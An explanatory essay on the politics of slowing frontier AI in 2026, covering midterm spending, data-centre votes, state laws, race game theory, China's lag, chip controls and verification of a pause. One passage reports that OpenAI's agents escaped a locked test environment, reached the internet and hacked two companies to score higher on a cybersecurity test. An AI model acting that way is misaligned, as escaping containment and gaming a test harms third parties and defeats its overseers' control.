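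Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. By June, Public First's side had spent nearly $28 million and Leading the Future's $22 million. But Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies had got little in return from 35 elections.

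Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, published race-by-race results in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Some of the races in which AI groups spent money, with figures from White and Stan, were:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
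| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

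These results are easy to overinterpret. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Republicans did badly across the country for many reasons, so most of those whom either network supported in close races would probably have lost anyway.

The New York primary is more informative because both candidates were Democrats. Bores had co-written the state's frontier AI law, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation.

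After that primary, the industry became more cautious. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become.

Spending on safe seats also makes a group's record look better than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Still, money spent on a sure winner can buy goodwill in Congress, so the AI industry's losses in November do not mean it has lost its influence there.

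Campaigning against data centres did not clearly win votes. Democrats who took a hard line on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Yet Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left less to distinguish the parties. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to run such advertisements.

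Public opinion can influence politicians without deciding an election. In the discussion Mills reported on, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both grown more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, but if both changed their positions because they expected to lose votes otherwise, public opinion had influenced them before the election.

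### Votes on data centres

Companies need land, electricity and usually local permission to build data centres, so opponents can act without waiting for Congress. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by about two to one to restrict future data centres. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) described the vote as the first of its kind. Monterey Park, California, banned data centres altogether by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

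On 3 November voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local contests. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the 27 measures that voters approved. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. Nine of the 41 contests were non-binding. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters refused to rezone four areas of residential land for industry. The advantage of the status quo makes a federal slowdown hard to pass, but it helped opponents in Wilmington because the developer was the one who needed a change.

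The 41 contests were not a representative sample of the country. Votes happen where people have already organized against a project or where a developer has proposed one, and 21 of the contests were in Ohio. But opposition in Ohio extends well beyond the communities that voted. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

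States have found it harder to act than towns have. By June 2026, 14 states had considered a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research centre in New York State. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one. JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026) reports that the bill would have prevented approval of data centres that use 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. The governor vetoed it. The House had approved the bill by 79 votes to 62, or 56%, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In November, voters in three local contests in Maine approved their own moratoriums.

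Transformer's weekly AI policy briefing, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, reports that New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium around the start of June. It also reports that labour unions helped defeat bills to restrict data centres in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania. Construction workers gain from the building boom, and organized groups like unions can outweigh a majority that doesn't feel strongly.

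How much all this slows AI is less clear. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks local opposition to data centers, estimated that opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. A company that fails in one town can often build in another, so it loses time and money but still gets its computing power. Mamo pointed out that some parts of the country want the investment.

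Local refusals would slow frontier AI only if they became common enough to make suitable sites scarce, or if they pushed projects to places with less electricity. They may already be making some projects smaller. The investor Kevin O'Leary agreed to halve the site of a planned data centre in Utah after lawmakers told him to cut it by 75%. Yet Grimes County, Texas, gave the rocket company SpaceX a property tax exemption for a chip factory despite residents' objections.

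In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders tried to use anger about data centres to win wider limits on AI. His bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The Senate sent it to a committee.

### Laws on AI development

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically on frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The Illinois law, SB 315, adds independent audits of whether a company follows its own safety plan. These laws show that majority support for regulation can lead to enforceable rules, even over opposition from parts of the industry.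 But under all three, a company that publishes its precautions, follows them and reports serious incidents can still train new models as fast as it likes.

The lawmakers behind the three laws do not think such laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. They still wanted governments to act, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. This suggests that turning public opinion into law may take too long, even when every step eventually succeeds.

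On the same day, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most far-reaching of the federal proposals. Its two main measures, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, are a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

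The bill's broad definition of superintelligence covers machines that could overthrow the government, but also any system that matches human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A court might decide that some AI models already on sale meet the second standard. The ban would then affect products that people use every day, and would probably be less popular than a ban on only the machines that could overthrow the government.

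Support in Congress was unclear when Sanders and Casar made their announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described the announcement mainly as a sign that Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policy. The bill has not become law.

More moderate bills have also struggled, for reasons largely unrelated to public opinion of AI. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would require independent audits of frontier developers and override some state laws. Transformer called it the best AI safety bill so far but expected it to fail. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms, Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical, and AI safety groups disagreed about whether to support it.

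The Democrats' victory in November removes one of these obstacles, but President Trump opposes slowing AI and can veto bills until January 2029. Unless he changes his mind, a federal law that slows AI before then would need many Republican votes, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. This is a strong reason to doubt that public opinion will bring about a compulsory national slowdown in the next two years, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could do so later.

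### Whether using AI is a form of consent

ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly users by June 2026, according to Transformer. One could argue that using it shows what these people really want, even if they tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Economists often trust choices over survey answers, because people usually have to spend time or money on a choice but give up nothing by answering a survey.

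People's use of AI tools is evidence that they find them worthwhile. Many would resent losing them, so a halt that took existing models away would probably meet more resistance than polls about the pace of AI suggest, whereas a slowdown would leave those models in place.

A person's choice shows only what they prefer among the available options. People can choose whether to use today's ChatGPT, but they cannot choose to have it along with slower development of its successors. If one user out of a billion quits, the pace of AI development stays almost the same, and that person loses the benefits while still facing the risks. So someone who wants slower AI development can reasonably keep using ChatGPT, just as a driver who wants a lower speed limit can reasonably keep up with traffic until the limit changes.

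Users also cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. A billion users are about an eighth of the world's population, and if AI puts people out of work or escapes human control, it will harm people who never used it. Unlike a purchase, a vote is open to non-users and its result binds everyone.

The Annenberg survey found that many AI users want limits on the technology. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests. She was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulating AI and wanted more protection for children and privacy.

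Some people treat their satisfaction with existing technology as a reason not to expand it. In Buchanan's focus groups, Mills reports, moderators explained that data centres help run services such as GPS navigation and Netflix. Some participants replied that those services already worked fine, and asked why anyone needed more data centres.

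## The argument from competition between companies and countries

Even if voters could push their own government into slowing AI, other countries might carry on. Dario Amodei made this argument forcefully in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, eight months before he began to ask for a slowdown. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". The formula for building powerful AI is so simple, he wrote, that if one company declines to build it, others will build it nearly as fast. If a law or an agreement held back every company in the democratic countries, authoritarian countries would keep going. Because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a promise, he wrote, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop".

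Competition between companies is easier to manage than competition between countries, because a government can bind every company in its territory at once. Amodei himself expected that industry standards and regulation could manage the race among companies within democracies. They would not address the stronger version of the competition premise, that at least one country, in practice China, would continue whatever the others offered.

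The essay also makes an exception that is hard to reconcile with the rest of its argument. Amodei was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but saw some chance of global restraint on AI that helps people make biological weapons, because dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks either. The same reasoning could apply to AI that nobody can control, since it would endanger the dictatorship that built it. A government's decision to hold back would depend on how it weighs that danger against the advantage of getting ahead.

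### Two versions of the race

Suppose that two sides, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Each side gets 4 if both slow down, 2 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. The numbers stand for how good a side thinks an outcome is, and each cell gives A's payoff followed by B's. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone pays 5:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
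| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by slowing down. A promise to slow down doesn't help by itself, because each side gains by breaking it.

In the assurance game, racing alone pays only 3:

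| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A still does better by racing if B races. But if B slows down, A now does better by slowing down too. Neither side would gain by being the only one to leave a joint slowdown or a race, so either outcome could last. Which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

The only difference between the tables is the payoff for racing alone, which depends on the prize and the danger. Suppose the side that races alone wins a prize worth 6 if all goes well and gets 0 if it causes a catastrophe. With a one-in-six chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 5 on average, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With a one-in-two chance it is worth 3, as in the assurance game. The change comes at one in three, where racing alone is worth 4. (This holds the other payoffs fixed, although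 more danger would also make a race between both sides worse.)

That calculation treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race, since both score 0. A government that scored a catastrophe at −20 would prefer a joint slowdown once the chance of one passed one in thirteen. So two governments with the same estimate of the danger can disagree about racing if one fears losing to its rival more than losing control of AI. If even one government's payoffs fit the prisoner's dilemma, it will race, and then the other will too.

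The prize is also uncertain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common view among US policymakers that whoever first builds human-level AI wins, because it can use its lead to get further ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts this view, though he agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues. He asks which capabilities a country must lead in, for how long, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a rival could copy the winning model within a few months, the prize might be worth 4.5 rather than 6, and even a one-in-six chance of catastrophe would make a joint slowdown the better choice.

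The case for the assurance game is strongest for dangers that everyone shares. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a catastrophic failure of control would hit countries both inside and outside a coalition. Many other dangers are less evenly shared. A government may expect to gain from AI-assisted cyberattacks or surveillance while its rivals are harmed, and the prisoner's dilemma probably describes those uses better.

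### Why more rivals and more information can add danger

In the payoff tables, racing is a single choice, but a developer can race more or less carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety competitors would give up to win.

Each team in their model has a level of skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

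If the winning team's AI is safe, that team gets a payoff of 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If the AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the level of safety at which no team would gain by changing its choice. If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, the answer is

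s = μ ÷ (e × n),

where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. A team that cuts its safety slightly has a better chance of winning, and this benefit is the same however many rivals it has. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if it wins. With more rivals a team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, and it cuts more.

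Information has a less obvious effect. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the best team always wins, but it has to take enough risk to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. It sets its safety at its lead divided by e, so a narrow lead leaves little room for precautions. Teams that know nothing cannot tell when the race is close, and choose a level of safety that suits the average case. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

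| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Halving enmity reduces the 42% to 23%. The other patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own skill, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make a disaster less likely, because only unskilled teams cut corners and they seldom win against many rivals. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own.

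This model explains how competition can lead careful people to neglect safety, but it gives little support to the claim that nobody will stop. Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody builds the AI, so the teams in the model cannot agree to wait. Each team also chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what its rivals do.

### Models in which developers can hold back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research advances at its own steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

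Suppose that both firms have just reached the limit of what is safe. They could race from then on, or keep pace with safety research. Keeping pace is at least as profitable for both if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ is the effective rate of disaster if both race, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is how fast each firm's profits grow when both race. The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down. If profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and safety research moves at half of top speed, keeping pace is better once the risk of disaster is about 10% a year.

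One firm might still gain by pulling ahead while the other waits, so Fudenberg and Koh worked out when neither firm would want to pull ahead. At low risk, only racing lasts, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can last, as in the assurance game. At high risk, only pacing can last. Faster safety research and patience about future profits both make pacing easier to sustain. The firms count a disaster only as lost profit. If they also cared about the people it harmed, they would hold back at lower levels of risk.

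Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Information adds danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, but teams in that model can use what they learn about their rivals only to decide how many corners to cut, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use this information to respond when a rival speeds up. Rivals that agree to slow down therefore probably need to share information, although sharing it without such an agreement is probably dangerous.

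Their players are firms, though they think the results might also apply to the US and China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states directly. Each state either races towards superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses. The model allows for the size of the gap between the two states, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Depending on these, it gives one of four results:

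- both states pause, because a catastrophe would cost far more than winning could bring;
- both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level;
- both would pause if they trusted each other, as in the assurance game;
- the leader pauses but the state behind it races, hoping to overtake.

A joint pause is more likely if winning brings a smaller advantage or losing control would do more harm. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes a pause more likely, since neither side can count on winning. Amodei's argument relies on the possibility that the leader pauses and the follower doesn't. Neither payoff table includes this case, because both treat the two sides as equals.

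Roussel and colleagues accept that there is currently little room for a moratorium, but think that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging. Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their conclusion also depends on the 15% figure, which they took from surveys of researchers' estimates of the chance of very bad outcomes. A government that put the risk at 1% would have to expect a far worse catastrophe before it preferred to pause.

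Most of these models have two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* justifies this by arguing that very few countries have the computing power and talent to compete. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race between the US and China, concedes that private companies and smaller states may also be players. A halt is much harder to arrange with more capable developers, because an agreement has to satisfy each of them.

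Competition is only part of what makes developers hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes the pressure to impatience for profits, competition for the prize, and the fact that others bear part of the harm from an accident. An agreement among rivals could remove the competition, but a company with no rivals might still go faster than is good for everyone else.

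### How far behind China is

Most estimates put Chinese developers close behind American ones, which limits how long the US could slow down alone without losing its lead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June 2026, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, but it was published by China Daily, a state newspaper with a reason to make the gap look small.

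Percentages like these are a poor guide to how much time separates two countries. They compare scores on the same day, and they shrink automatically as both countries' models approach the top of a test. If one model scores 96 and another 93, the gap is about 3%, but the second model's developer might need a month or a year to close it.

Estimates of China's lag in months are more useful here. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the gap might reach nine months because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

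Companies also keep some models private, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the gap between public models. But Amodei wants a slowdown to add a year or two, which is longer than either estimate of the lead. If China kept up its pace and the US slowed that much alone, the US would probably lose its lead before the slowdown ended.

However, it is unclear whether China would keep up its pace. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the question to ask is how large the gap between US and Chinese models would be if the US slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the US through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models.

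A follower can catch up with the leader by copying, but can't get much further that way. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones might catch up quickly and then advance only as fast as their own resources allowed. Losing the lead would matter a great deal to anyone who wants the US to stay ahead. Someone who mainly fears uncontrollable AI would have much less reason to worry about a Chinese developer that caught up and then moved slowly.

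### Whether China is racing

The case that China is racing rests partly on its government's 2017 plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Eddie Wu, the head of the technology company Alibaba, has also announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used his announcement to argue against a moratorium. The shrinking gap shows that Chinese developers can follow closely even with fewer good chips, and China Daily reported that a growing number of them now match the advances of DeepSeek, the best known.

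China's rulers also have strong reasons to want powerful AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that such AI could soon let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and could change the balance of power among nations. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from rules that hold them back, but the warning is still plausible.

The argument that China is not racing, or at least not towards superintelligence, rests on its government's priorities. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely industry and the public use AI, and focuses much less on building the most powerful system. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese developers favour leaner, more efficient models and may accept some loss of performance. They may prefer cheap and useful AI, but a shortage of chips would lead to the same choice.

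The Chinese government also controls AI companies closely. Since 2023 it has required those that offer chatbots to the public to undergo security assessments. These rules mostly concern political content, so they are weak evidence that the government fears losing control of AI, but they do show that it will restrict AI when it sees a threat to itself. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that Amodei now thinks China might limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. He called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low", but added "we should try". In January he had seen no way to convince authoritarian countries at all.

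Neither case shows what China would do if the US slowed down. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a side does better by racing if its rival is racing. China's government would therefore be expected to try to catch up whether it was determined to win or would gladly stop if the US did. American behaviour is just as ambiguous to observers in Beijing. China's response to a serious offer of a joint slowdown would be a better test.

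### What chip controls change

The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train frontier models, and Amodei wrote in January that China was several years behind in its ability to mass-produce them. Testifying to the US Senate on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

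The gap would very likely be even smaller if China could buy as many chips as it wanted, so the fact that it is shrinking doesn't show that the export controls have failed. Developers can partly get around the controls by smuggling chips and by using distillation, which lets them benefit from chips they don't have. That is probably why Ahmed's forecast of a wider gap included the crackdown on distillation as well as the export controls.

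Chip controls also weaken Amodei's January argument, as he partly recognized. In the same essay he proposed denying chips to authoritarian countries for a few years, which would give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* contains a mathematical version of this idea, in which the leading team can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. If the controls work, democracies can slow down somewhat without China's agreement. Amodei called this "slight moderation", which is fair if the lead is only months.

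However, chip controls may make it harder to agree on a joint slowdown. China would be promising to stay behind a country that was deliberately holding it back, and it might reasonably suspect that the US wanted to make its lead permanent. The controls also give China a reason to develop its own chips, which would make it harder to restrain. But a country with few chips has fewer places to hide a large training run, which would make an agreement easier to check.

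### Whether anyone could check an agreement

The last part of Amodei's argument is that nobody could enforce an agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic on what a meaningful slowdown or pause would require. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that both the US and China would have to take part.

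Imperfect checks can keep an agreement in place. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a side that secretly races gets 5 if nobody notices. If the other side finds out in time and races too, both get 2. If the chance of being found out in time is d, the cheating side gets 5 − 3d on average. That is less than the 4 it would get from keeping the agreement when d is above 1/3. If racing alone gave 10, d would have to be above 3/4. In the assurance game, nobody gains by cheating, so checks only have to reassure each side that the other is slowing down.

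Most proposals for verification start with chips, because they are physical objects and hard to make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory to the data centre and count them there. The largest data centres also use as much electricity as a city, so satellites and power records could reveal undeclared sites. The main gap in this tracking is the chips that companies have already bought or smuggled. A country could also spread a training run over many small sites, which would be slower but harder to spot.

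Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for, since a data centre training a new model can look much the same from outside as one running an existing one for customers. Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed a solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors could later check that the records accounted for the snapshots. Monitoring chip sales would make it hard to build up a secret supply. For this to work, chips would need hardware that a government could not tamper with even if it physically held them, and older chips would need to be replaced or inspected more closely.

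Inspectors on site could learn things that no chip would record. Amodei wants frontier AI companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as some bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. He regards this as the key step in making commitments to pacing verifiable, and Anthropic has begun to provide such access. But this is much easier within one country than between rivals. The US and China would each worry that the other's inspectors were stealing model designs, and inspectors can visit only the sites they know about.

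A cruder agreement might be easier to check. The blog Continuations suggests limiting new computing capacity, arguing that AI systems will need massive additions to it to improve themselves. It answers the objection that the US and China don't trust each other by pointing out that the US and the Soviet Union didn't either. Those two countries did manage to limit their missiles, so the comparison is somewhat encouraging. But an AI model, unlike a missile, can be copied, and a stolen copy can run anywhere with enough chips.

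A limit on computing power would also weaken over time. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If an agreement limited training runs to a tenth of what a dangerous model would need, better methods would make up the difference in about two years at that rate (log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1), or sooner if AI speeds up the research. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but eventually it would cover so many ordinary computers that nobody could monitor them all.

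Governments have not built a system that combines these methods. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technology for them. Amodei was therefore right that no meaningful enforcement mechanism existed, but that was partly because few people had tried to create one. The known gaps in these methods matter more the longer an agreement has to last, so verification looks much more promising for a pause of a year or two than for an indefinite halt.

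## Offers to slow down if others do

A company that will not slow down alone can promise to do so if its rivals do too. Anthropic made an offer like this in June 2026, and by mid-September the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly supported slowing down in some form. If they meant it, competition between American companies is a weaker obstacle to slowing down than it looks, and the argument that competitors will never stop depends mainly on China and on governments that refuse to help.

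### How a conditional offer works

One side loses almost nothing by offering to slow down if its rival verifiably does the same. If the rival refuses, both sides keep racing, as they would have anyway. If it accepts and both keep their word, both are better off than if they had raced. This holds in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, although in the prisoner's dilemma each side would also gain by cheating.

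Rivals may learn from an honest offer to slow down that the company making it would prefer that nobody raced. A company that expected to win the race safely would have some reason not to make the offer, because others might accept it.

The trouble is that cheap offers are easy to fake. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is sincere, meaning that it would keep to a joint slowdown. It also thinks that a sincere rival would make a public offer 90% of the time, and an insincere one 60% of the time, for the good publicity. If the rival makes the offer, the chance that it is sincere rises to

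(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

With the assurance game payoffs used earlier, slowing down is the better choice only if the chance that the rival slows too is above two-thirds. The offer helps, but not enough. Now suppose the rival does something expensive, which a sincere company would do 60% of the time and an insincere one 10%. The same calculation gives 86%, and slowing down becomes the better choice. (All these percentages are invented. The point is that an action counts for more than an offer when insincere companies are unlikely to copy it.)

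An offer to slow down is harder to fake if it has definite terms, so that everyone can tell when the company must slow down. It also needs a way for outsiders to check compliance and a penalty for breaking it, which might be a fine or just the certainty that the other companies would speed up again.

### Anthropic's old pledge and its June offer

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever other companies did. TIME magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this promise because its leaders thought that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to delay only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

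The conditional offer came on 4 June in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The paper is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point, but Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May.

Claude was also getting better at deciding what to try next. Anthropic asked Claude models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong direction. In April the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November. The test favoured Claude, because Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

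Favaro and Clark wrote that if systems for verifying a slowdown existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They stated this as an expectation rather than a promise. They also said that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but their offer did not specify any of these.

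Favaro and Clark wanted a condition because, although one company could pause immediately, they said this would mainly change who was in front. The US and the Soviet Union had managed to verify a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but building the trust and inspection systems for such agreements took decades, and Favaro and Clark did not think the world had that long. Anthropic promised to help build the systems that a pause would need.

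The day before, OpenAI had published a report arguing for a different approach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### The July statement by AI company employees

An accident brought the two companies closer. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for what it could do.

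A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening in *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that they worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller developers. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026), and the names included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Dario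 Amodei also signed. The statement did not commit any developer to anything, because individuals signed it rather than companies.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, stressed the difference between having the option to slow down and using it. He said that until the Hugging Face breach he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because it was premature and the tools for doing it were poor. Someone who holds that view can still want the option, so the July request had wider appeal than a request for a slowdown would have.

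Critics accused the signatories of trying to shape regulation in their employers' favour, of displaying their virtue and of being naive about China. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) said these criticisms had merit, as did a fourth, that the industry could stop the work itself but was asking Washington to do so.

The fourth criticism is right about each company's own pace. It is a weaker objection to what the statement requested, because only a government can inspect Chinese data centres or negotiate with Beijing. The tools for this will take time to build, whether or not anyone uses them.

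Some opponents may have disagreed with the signatories more about the speed of AI than about safety. Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people who want AI to go "fast" have in mind a pace that is extremely fast by historical standards but far slower than many signatories expect. If so, a pace slower than the signatories expect might still be about as fast as their opponents want.

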